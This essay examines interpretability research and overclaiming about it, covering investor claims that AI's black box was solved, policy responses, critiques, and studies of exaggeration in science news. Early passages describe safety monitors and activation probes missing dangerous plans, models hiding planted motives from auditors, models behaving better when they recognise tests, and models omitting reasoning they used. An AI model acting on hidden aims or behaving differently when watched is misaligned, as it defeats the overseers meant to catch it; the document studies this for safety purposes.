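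Nanda therefore recommended combining imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous plans and a probe on the activations misses 30%. If their failures are independent, together they miss $0.2 \times 0.3$, or 6%. If the probe misses every plan that the monitor misses, the combined rate stays at 20%. Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability. Even a 6% miss rate is 60 times the 0.1% which that definition allows.

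Later evidence supports Nanda's view that interpretability adds a useful layer. Explanations of Claude's activations and its own words each revealed some awareness of being tested that the other missed. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda also described himself as a "big convert" to probes because they are simple and work. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view of the most ambitious version of interpretability as "probably dead".

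Later evidence has been less favorable to Nanda's preference for monitoring models' written reasoning. He called it an easier way to make progress than interpretability, and OpenAI's account of the July incident supports that view. But one reader had objected that future models might reason in ways people cannot read, and the reports on Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that models are moving toward this. That shift makes white-box monitoring more important, though no more reliable.

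He also acknowledged that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he could not foresee. AI systems now run some interpretability investigations and can examine far more transcripts than people can. So far this has made it easier to generate and test explanations, which is the best-supported use of interpretability. Nobody has used it to certify that a model has no hidden aims.

### How far the 2027 target is from being met

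In December 2026, Anthropic was still far from its goal that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Auditors found a model's single, deliberately planted motive in at most 15% of attempts. The test was hard because they did not have the training data, but developers looking for an unknown problem may not know which data to search. In the more realistic assessment of Mythos Preview, several teams using many methods missed the behaviours that mattered most.

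Amodei had also hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. In its September system card, Anthropic wrote only that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It was still improving the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and they also blocked some harmless ones.

Anthropic's broader argument about hidden aims still depends on probability. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way the current models were trained, and the company's alignment assessment. One limitation it listed was that test awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed. To meet the 2027 target, Anthropic would need to show high detection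 rates for many kinds of problem, including problems that nobody had planted.

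## Interpretability claims in policy and their cost to credibility

At the end of 2026, interpretability still could not show that a model had no hidden problems. Three years earlier, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI models. The firm made the same claim to legislators in Washington and London.

### The Andreessen Horowitz statements

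In a letter to President Biden published in November 2023, the firm wrote that advocates of AI safety guidelines often refer to the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector", which it did not name, "have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models", meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter. The programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, and about a dozen others also signed it, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page by campaigners who consider advanced AI extremely dangerous.

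On 6 December 2023 Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), he addressed the concern that AI models are black boxes and told senators that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

That sentence ends a paragraph about why open-source software is secure. Casado argued that thousands or even millions of people search each line of published code for flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". This familiar argument about ordinary software does not apply to a language model, because reading the model's published weights does not reveal how it works. Casado's argument therefore depended on the black box problem having been solved.

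The firm also submitted evidence to a UK House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* repeated the "resolved" sentence and shared other passages with Casado's statement. In it, the firm argued that academics need open models because they cannot afford to build their own, and warned about competition with China. The firm changed many references from the US to the UK, but still wrote that "America's AI leadership is crucial". It was evidently reusing text, which may help explain how the same false sentence reached three audiences.

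The word "resolved" implies nearly complete coverage. *If Anyone Builds It* compares language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could state exactly what each number in the program meant and predict with some confidence what would happen if they changed it. Nobody could do anything close to this for a large language model in 2023. The firm also implied assurance by referring to "integrity", and it offered no evidence for either claim.

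Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. He called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was accurate to say people don't understand how neural networks work.

By June 2024, Carmack had said that the statement was "clearly incorrect" and that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, but that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado had also acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim was untrue. The campaigners at If Anyone Builds It knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

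Carmack's admission shows that distinguished signatories may be weak evidence of a document's accuracy. An official who saw LeCun's and Carmack's signatures could reasonably have assumed that experts had checked the technical claims.

### What legislators did with the claim

The House of Lords committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence for its report *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. The report cited Andreessen Horowitz on several subjects, including the market power of closed models, the danger that large companies would shape regulation in their own favour, and the view that fears about human extinction were distracting people from more immediate risks.

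The committee took the opposite view to the firm on black boxes. It explained that people cannot always trace how a model uses a particular input to produce its output, citing the charity Sense about Science. Later it described language models as "very complex and poorly understood".

This affected the committee's advice. The committee thought it was too early to use language models in critical national infrastructure or the legal system, and warned that a sudden failure in a water or power network could be extremely difficult to fix. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems, told the committee that civil aviation engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. After a 2014 failure in UK air traffic control, for example, engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. He did not believe anyone could yet analyse language models in this way.

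The committee was more receptive to the firm's broader case for open models. It advised the government not to stifle low-risk open models, and thought that banning highly capable ones entirely would be disproportionate. It gave other reasons, including fair competition and the likelihood that a ban would fail. It also wanted the UK's AI Safety Institute to review how far developers could safely publish the weights of some models.

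Casado's effect on the Senate is harder to judge. The Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists contributions from Yoshua Bengio and Malo Bourgon, who were far more worried about advanced AI than he was. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that competition among open-source developers could be a powerful aid to safety, but only if leading developers took a more modular approach. This is much weaker than saying that the industry had already made open models safe to trust. Senators also included transparency and explainability in a separate forum, according to the Senate roadmap that followed.

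### Whether AI companies shared the blame

Golden Gate Claude cannot have prompted the claim, because Anthropic released it six months after the letter. Anthropic had published one relevant advance about a month before the letter, in which its researchers found readable features in a single-layer language model. Andreessen Horowitz may have been thinking of that research, or of no particular research.

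In May 2024, people were still arguing over whether interpretability researchers bore some responsibility for the Andreessen Horowitz statement. In the comments on Stephen Casper's critique *EIS XIII*, one reader took a criticism of Anthropic to be about that statement and thought it unfair. The reader conceded that Anthropic might have made dubious claims about how much its work would help safety, but pointed out that its researchers had never suggested the problem was solved. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, had just told the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us", and in the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's researchers expressed doubt about whether their measures captured what mattered. The reader concluded that the investors were to blame for the error.

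Casper thought these points "basically fair" and agreed that Olah's team had been clear about how much remained to be done. But he argued that when the public or officials believe that interpretability has solved the problem, or definitely will, people have to ask where they got that idea. He expected that claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to that belief.

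Someone else suggested that researchers write defensively, so that hostile readers could not easily misuse their statements, but accepted that this might take more effort than it was worth. Another participant blamed only Andreessen Horowitz and did not believe that Anthropic's publicity had misled the firm.

The sentence Casper quoted comes from the May 2024 paper, so neither it nor Golden Gate Claude can explain a letter from the previous November. His argument applies better to later misunderstandings. For instance, some headlines about reading Claude's "thoughts" took their wording from Anthropic's titles, which the company could have worded differently. It is much harder to see what a researcher could have written to prevent the 2023 statement, since it cited no research and at least one signatory had not read it carefully. Several researchers did correct the claim in public afterward.

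### How other policy texts treat interpretability

Government and religious leaders have since written about interpretability more cautiously. The main examples are the Lords report, the European Union's AI Act, the US government's AI Action Plan and an encyclical (a formal letter) by Pope Leo XIV.

| Text | What it asks for | How it treats interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz letter, November 2023 | Lighter treatment of open-source AI | An available safeguard |
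| House of Lords report, February 2024 | Caution about high-stakes uses while problems such as interpretability remain | A research need |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring of high-risk systems | Not a general condition for use |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Government investment in interpretability, control and robustness | A research need |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Deeper scientific research into AI | A research need |

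The US plan acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. It said this made it difficult to use advanced AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, and proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Like Andreessen Horowitz, the Trump administration generally opposed heavy regulation of AI, but it did so without pretending that the black box problem was solved.

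Amodei had also stopped short of asking governments to require interpretability tests, even though Amodei presented understanding models as a task of "overriding importance".

The pope reasoned that people need to know how AI works before they can judge it morally. He wrote that current systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework in which the intelligence "grows". He added that people know very little about the systems' internal representations. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, trace the comparison to growth to Olah, who has long described AI in biological terms and sat beside the pope at the launch of the encyclical.

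Olah made bolder claims in person. He told the audience that researchers had found "evidence of introspection" in AI systems, along with internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. He then said he did not know what this meant. The encyclical asks for research, which is a reasonable response to that uncertainty. But a listener might have believed that researchers had discovered much more than the encyclical assumes.

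### The criticism in "Reify This"

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht object to the basic method of interpretability research. They argue that researchers reify the patterns they find in models, treating these abstractions as if they were real objects. They compare this with the history of intelligence testing.

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that summarises many measurements with a few new variables, to look for a single quantity behind the scores, which he identified as general intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later objected that the method can produce such a summary from any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues illustrate this with data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

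A related method, principal component analysis, makes it easy to see why. Suppose there are $n$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, which is zero or more. The best single summary then accounts for this share of the variation in the scores:

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.3, the share is 37%. This number depends only on the correlations, so it would be the same whether one underlying ability caused them or many separate abilities each affected several tests. The calculation therefore cannot show that general intelligence exists as a single thing.

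The comparison works well against some existence claims. Sparse autoencoders also produce features from any activations, even those of untrained models, so we can't assume that each feature is a natural unit that researchers discovered.

But interpretability researchers can change a pattern inside a model and see how the answer changes, whereas Spearman could not raise one person's general intelligence and repeat the tests. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude shows that the pattern affects the answer in a way that fits its label, a test that a summary of cat whiskers and boat speeds would fail. The swap does not prove that the model contains a tidy object called "spider".

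Weatherby and colleagues also point out that researchers at different AI companies disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them. They consider this a reason to doubt Olah's account of a new science of artificial cognition. The disagreement is a reason for governments not to rely on the field's current tools, but it does not count against the pope's request for more research, which could help resolve it.

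### The "open-box fallacy"

Andreessen Horowitz treated the black box as already open, but some people may make the opposite mistake and refuse to use any AI system until someone can explain its internal workings. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that evidence about a model's internal workings can make its use safer, but calls it a fallacy to demand that such evidence decide whether anyone may use the system.

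Konrad and colleagues conclude that regulators should approve particular uses of models rather than models in general, partly because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In a field experiment, management consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on a complex problem beyond the AI's abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without it to reach a correct answer.

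They also compare AI with human experts. A hospital can let a surgeon operate without a theory of the surgeon's brain because it relies on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, legal liability and the power to withdraw permission. They propose six similar requirements for AI: a defined scope of use, results that outsiders can check, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a plan for withdrawing the system.

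Each requirement $i$ gets a value $v_i(d)$ for a particular use $d$, which is 1 if it is in place and documented and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest value:

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

Suppose a hospital meets five of the six requirements but has no plan for withdrawing its system. Averaging would give it a respectable score of 5/6, or about 0.83. Using the lowest value instead gives 0, so the hospital could not use the system until it had a plan.

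This is a demanding rule. Konrad and colleagues roughly graded existing oversight in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and gave each field a low grade on at least one requirement. In medicine, the weakness was monitoring. A review of 692 AI-based medical devices approved in the US found that the documents for only 62 (9%) included a study to track performance after release. If a low grade counts as 0, none of the five would pass. Konrad and colleagues see this as a way to identify what needs repair first, but a regulator would also have to consider the harm from withdrawing useful systems in the meantime.

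They discuss several objections. One is that some fields have no reliable way to check an AI system's output. In those fields, they would let the system advise a responsible human but not act alone. Another is that interpretability may be necessary for finding a model's deceptive goals. They agree that looking inside the model is plausibly the most direct way to find them, but reply that understanding a problem does not guarantee the ability to fix it. In one clinical study they cite, researchers could detect information about hazards in a model's activations 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it.

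Interpretability should not be the deciding test for approving a system, because existing tools cannot reliably show that a model has no dangerous hidden goal. This is a better reason than the inability to fix such a model, since a regulator could refuse approval if a tool reliably showed that the goal was present.

The comparison with surgeons has a weakness too, because much of a surgeon's record comes from real operations, whereas developers must judge a new model largely by tests that it may recognise. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing tests from real use, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. They recommend using several kinds of independent evaluator, which would help with many problems, but a model could recognise all of their tests. Looking inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that its good behaviour partly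 depended on test awareness, so this kind of examination can be worth requiring as one source of evidence, even if it should not settle the decision.

It is also unclear how many policymakers commit the fallacy. Konrad and colleagues write that people often treat AI as unsafe to authorise until someone can explain its internals, but the laws they describe generally require monitoring, audits or reasons for a decision. These examples suggest that the demand for a full explanation is more common in debate than in legislation.

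### False reassurance and impossible rules

The most direct danger of the 2023 claim was that officials would believe it and drop safeguards they would otherwise have wanted. The firm tried to reassure two governments, but the Lords committee was not persuaded. Such harm is plausible, but no public evidence connects the claim to a decision to weaken a particular rule.

Other officials might have found such a claim harder to check. The committee asked ten UK regulators about their staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists or AI governance specialists, and the medicines and medical devices regulator had two data scientists and the equivalent of one and a half governance specialists. The committee warned that officials without technical knowledge may come to depend on a narrow group of private-sector experts. If one of those experts told them that a company could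 explain its model's decisions, they might have nobody on staff who could test the claim.

An overstated claim could also lead officials to demand too much. A legislator who believed the industry had solved the black box problem might require a full explanation of every AI decision. Companies could not honestly provide this, and might instead offer explanations that sound convincing but do not describe what the model did. Language models already produce such explanations. Research cited by Konrad and colleagues found that models often fail to mention hints they used to reach an answer.

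Konrad and colleagues argue that requiring companies to explain a model's mechanism would be a mistake, but they do not measure the downsides. Lawmakers can ask for something more achievable. US credit law, for example, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said this applied equally to decisions by black-box algorithms, though it later withdrew that guidance. A lender can meet such a rule by choosing a simpler model, which may be less accurate, but applicants get reasons they can check and dispute.

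Some systems are opaque because companies keep them secret, not because of the limits of interpretability. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, subject to some cautions. Later research found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than a simple model that used two pieces of information. Critics objected to the company's secrecy, which it could have ended without any scientific breakthrough. Salvaggio thinks the phrase "black box" helps companies excuse this kind of opacity.

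The UK government's 2023 plan for AI regulation was more flexible. It asked existing regulators to take account of "appropriate transparency and explainability". The Lords committee supported explainability in principle but warned that it appeared particularly difficult for language models. Accepting a claim that this problem was solved would have removed the reason to ask only for "appropriate" explainability.

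### Funding and trust

If people expect interpretability to make AI safe within a few years and it does not, they may stop funding it. So far this is mostly a prediction. Google DeepMind's team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders after disappointing results, but there researchers chose to try other methods; outside funders did not abandon the field. The AI Action Plan and the encyclical both called for more interpretability research after those results were public.

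A claim of complete success could threaten funding sooner, since funders have little reason to pay for research on a solved problem. By contrast, the campaigners at If Anyone Builds It guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it needs to be, a hundredfold range that shows how uncertain they are. About a decade ago, they urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could. The foundation did not, but they would still support spending the money.

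Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the same campaigners, has shown that someone can be excited by a demonstration without exaggerating it. In 2024 Transluce, an independent research lab, investigated why a small open model ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Its researchers found activity associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 if both are dates or verses. When they suppressed the activity for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work enthusiastically, but observed that a programmer could easily have fixed such a mistake in a five-line program.

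Overclaiming may also make people less willing to believe accurate warnings. Samuel Bowman made a similar argument about critics who understate what language models can do. The Lords committee noted in its report that some organisations may have an interest in emphasising or downplaying AI risks, so it already had reason to discount statements from both sides.

Andreessen Horowitz has probably lost some credibility through Casado's false claim that the industry had solved the black box problem. In the same statement, he accused people who warn of human extinction of offering "minimal or no data" and called for "factual, data-driven analysis". His opponents now quote the false claim against the firm. They may also use it to dismiss the firm's better arguments, such as its warning about large companies shaping regulation, which the Lords committee took seriously.

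AI companies face suspicion even when they admit ignorance. Weatherby and colleagues describe the pope's remark that developers do not design every detail of their models as a quotation from the companies' own publicity, although the remark is accurate. Salvaggio is similarly suspicious of the phrase "black box." These are a few writers' reactions, and neither essay shows that exaggerated interpretability claims caused them. For a clearer test, researchers could show people an overstated claim and then its correction, and measure whether they became less likely to believe a true warning from the same source.

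## What reduces exaggeration in research news

Most measurements of exaggeration in research news come from health, where researchers have compared papers with the press releases and news stories about them. Much of the exaggeration in the news stories was already in the press releases, and more carefully worded releases seemed to get as much news coverage, or only slightly less.

### Where exaggeration enters health news

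Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 health press releases issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They looked at advice to readers, causal claims based only on correlations, and claims about people based on research on animals, cells or simulations.

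They rated causal wording on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" scored low, "might increase cancer risk" scored higher, and "increases cancer risk" scored highest. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the paper's, so they did not measure exaggeration in the paper itself.

| Kind of statement | Releases that went beyond the paper | Exaggerated news after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated news after other releases |
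|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People inferred from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% after other releases. The percentage was 4.5 times as high, but the odds were about 20 times as high (about 4.3 compared with 0.2).

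This correlation does not prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. A press officer and a journalist might, for example, independently exaggerate the same paper on chocolate and heart disease. Sumner and colleagues still considered releases the likely source, partly because journalists rely on them heavily. They held scientists mostly responsible, since scientists usually help draft the releases and approve them.

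Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The pattern held for causal claims and for claims about people, but not for advice. They suspected this was because exaggerated advice is hard to define. For example, a press officer who adds a warning not to eat too much chocolate goes beyond the paper without exaggerating its findings.

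More recent studies have found similar problems. *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026) examined 61 press releases about a brain disease associated with repeated head impacts. In 39 of them, the causal language was stronger than in the paper's abstract. The scoring was crude because it counted words such as "increase" and "effect" whatever the sentence meant. Outside health, *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (Albergaria, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found more speculation and promises in press releases and news than in papers.

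### A randomised test of press releases

To test whether better releases lead to better news, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, worked with nine UK press offices, which sent them 312 releases before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups:

- In the first group, they suggested changes to make the headline and main claims match the evidence. This meant cautious wording for observational studies and direct causal wording for experiments.
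- In the second, they suggested a statement about whether the study could establish a cause.
- In the third, they suggested both.
- In the control group, they suggested only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could reject any suggestion. Where the researchers had suggested claims that better matched the evidence, 56% of news headlines fitted the evidence, compared with 52% elsewhere. This difference was small but statistically significant, and it came from the group that received both kinds of suggestion. The differences in the main claims of news stories (62% compared with 60%) and in explicit statements about causes (15% compared with 10%) were not significant.

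The trial had trouble detecting an effect because journalists received similar releases from every group. Press offices had already become more cautious before the researchers suggested changes, and they rejected some of the suggestions. With the intervention, 91% of main claims in releases about observational studies fitted the evidence, compared with 82% without it.

Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final wording, regardless of group. News headlines fitted the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it did not. A statement about causes appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one, and in fewer than 1% otherwise. These differences are much larger, but they are again correlations, because press offices that chose careful wording may have differed in other ways.

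Neither comparison found that caution reduced coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases led to news whether or not the researchers had suggested better-matched claims. For statements about causes, the figures were 53% with the suggestion and 56% without. An earlier study of 996 releases, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), also found no loss of coverage when releases included caveats.

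Press offices may be able to improve without a formal intervention. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that 28% of releases overstated causal claims in early 2014 and 13% did in early 2015, just after the first Sumner study came out. The Sumner study may not have caused the fall, since the rate had been only 19% in 2011.

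Even a large improvement in releases has a smaller effect on the news. Suppose 70% of stories exaggerate after an overstated release and 15% after an accurate one. The expected rates of exaggerated news are then:

$$0.70 \times 28\% + 0.15 \times 72\% \approx 30\%$$

$$0.70 \times 13\% + 0.15 \times 87\% \approx 22\%$$

Overstatement would fall by more than half in releases but by only about a quarter in the news. The observed fall in the news, from 30% to 20%, was close to that projection but not statistically significant.

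### How readers respond to uncertainty

Cautious posts about research may be shared slightly less on social media. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than two million Twitter posts about research. Among posts by the same person, a one-standard-deviation increase in uncertainty was associated with about 4% fewer shares. In an experiment, 292 participants were also slightly less willing to share uncertain messages, and trusted them less.

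However, some of the confident messages in that experiment were exaggerations. One original post reported that a probiotic "may increase" amino acid absorption. In the confident version, the study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption. The experiment therefore partly measured how much attention writers lose by refusing to exaggerate.

Stating uncertainty seems to do little harm to trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. The effect may depend on the kind of uncertainty. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility, while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative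 effect.

Specific numbers seem to be safer for public trust than vague warnings. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed COVID-19 statistics to more than 10,000 people. Adding a numerical range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. Mentioning only that uncertainty existed could reduce trust in both. By analogy, an AI company would do better to write that a method worked on about a quarter of prompts than that it "has limitations".

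Early caution may also protect trust if a finding turns out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes research in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines were less effective than a government representative had first said. Their trust generally fell, but less if the first message had mentioned uncertainty.

### How far the health research applies

Some interpretability coverage fits the pattern in health news. For example, the headlines about Claude's "thoughts" echoed Anthropic's own titles. But journalists also added their own exaggerations, such as the headlines about understanding AI by 2027.

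The health percentages cannot show how common exaggeration is in AI news. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that AI developers themselves often describe their systems in magical or superhuman terms, but it does not measure how often the news exaggerates.

AI companies also differ from universities in that they often publish their papers on their own websites without journal review, so a post can match the paper and still be wrong. Journal review would not fully solve this. Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of the observational health papers in their 2014–15 sample already made causal claims. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* examined 62 studies and found no available protocol for any of them, which made it harder to tell planned analyses from later additions.

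Universities want prestige and funding, but AI companies also have products to sell and investors to attract. These companies can reach the public directly through posts and videos, and outsiders often cannot repeat their experiments because the models are private.

Health researchers have also mostly measured a different kind of overclaiming. Their scales measure whether writers turn a correlation into a cause, but interpretability researchers can often justify causal wording with steering experiments. In interpretability news, the bigger problems are claims about coverage or usefulness, and words such as "thoughts". "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" contains no causal claim, so it would pass the test that Sumner and colleagues applied to causal wording.

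### Four practices in interpretability

Some interpretability researchers give baselines and failure rates in public posts, or label early findings as preliminary, as in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Some also release tools that let outsiders try their own examples, or publish outside reviews on the day of a release. Most of the evidence that these practices reduce overclaiming is indirect.

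| Practice | Real use | Overclaiming it could reduce | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines and failure rates in the public post | Anthropic's May 2026 post compared AI auditors using natural language autoencoders with auditors using other tools | Usefulness and coverage | Indirect, from caveats in health news |
| Preliminary notes | Anthropic's notes on choosing features for steering | Early existence and causal claims that readers take as settled | No known measurement |
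| Public tools | Neuronpedia's demonstration of the Jacobian lens | Causal and coverage claims based on selected examples | Users found exceptions, but the effect on public beliefs is unknown |
| Same-day outside reviews | The commentaries of July 2026 | Usefulness claims and disputed interpretations | Indirect, from expert quotations in health news |

The auditing result in Anthropic's May 2026 post is a good example of the first practice. Readers could see that auditors did better with the new tool than with others but still usually failed. However, the post's subtitle referred to "thoughts". In the trial by Adams and colleagues, headlines improved only when the researchers had suggested both better-matched claims and an explicit statement about causes. They had not designed the trial to test this combination, but the result is a reason to fix the title as well as add caveats.

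Preliminary notes let researchers publish modest results that they might otherwise leave unpublished or make sound more important. Anthropic said that some of its notes came from projects it expected to publish more about, while others were minor points that would probably never become papers. The note on steering features included a baseline and called the problem "far from solved". Labeling a result as preliminary helps only if people who repeat it keep the label.

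Public tools let readers rerun some interpretability experiments, whereas readers of health news cannot rerun a drug trial. When one user of the Neuronpedia demonstration tried the paper's Spanish-to-French experiment and got a different result, other people could try the same prompt. Such attempts would be more informative if the website recorded how often they succeeded.

*Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) found that stories quoting an independent expert exaggerated causal claims less often. Of 46 such stories, 13% exaggerated a causal claim, compared with 28% of 612 stories without such a quotation. New quotations in general made no difference, so the effort of getting a quotation does not seem to explain the gap. However, the 13% is only six stories, and careful journalists may be more likely to consult outside experts.

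Publishing reviews with a paper saves journalists that work, although they may not quote the reviews. Axios, for example, did not quote them in July 2026. Reviews can also improve the research, as Dehaene and Naccache's draft did. A company that chooses its own reviewers can still leave out its harshest critics.

Researchers should also state the limits of their work themselves. In *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, Torres Vera summarises research in which readers thought scientists were more objective when those scientists disclosed uncertainty about their own work. Readers trusted the study less when outside scientists raised the doubts.

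According to the Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings*, the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre proposed that journals treat press releases as part of the scientific publication, hold authors to account for exaggeration and publish criticism of the releases. AI companies could easily do something similar, since they often publish both the paper and the post about it. They could add corrections to the post and link to criticism of it.

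### The case for vivid demonstrations

A vivid demonstration can attract people who would never read a technical paper. Golden Gate Claude, which was online for 24 hours, seems to have introduced many people to steering. It also attracted scrutiny, including a later attempt to reproduce it with the Eiffel Tower. Some viewers may have gone on to work in the field, but this is harder to trace.

In August 1996, a team that included NASA scientists reported possible evidence of ancient life in a meteorite from Mars. Albergaria and colleagues write that NASA counted more than a thousand US television stories about the finding in less than a week, and that the attention helped establish astrobiology research at the agency. Scientists have since found no compelling evidence of fossils in the meteorite.

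The lead author, David McKay, spoke cautiously at the press conference, and the story still received enormous coverage because the mere possibility of life on Mars was exciting. So although the field benefited from a claim that did not hold up, the case is weak evidence that overclaiming helps a field.

Exaggeration may still bring some advantages. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations and public attention*, studied more than 130,000 abstracts from three leading journals. Abstracts with about two more promotional words, such as "unprecedented", received 9–14% more citations a year and 5–11% more online mentions. This may be because researchers with more important findings use such words more often. A Dutch study cited by Bratton and colleagues (2019) found that exaggerated press releases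 were 1.5 times as likely to get news coverage. The UK studies detected no such advantage, but were too small to rule out a moderate one.

A good demonstration can keep most of its appeal when it is described accurately. People enjoyed Golden Gate Claude for its absurd answers, and probably would have enjoyed it just as much if Anthropic had mentioned that a prompt could produce something similar. Anthropic could also have written in its March 2025 post that researchers found signs of planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. The carrot and rabbit example would still have made a good story, and readers might have wondered what Claude was doing in the other poems.
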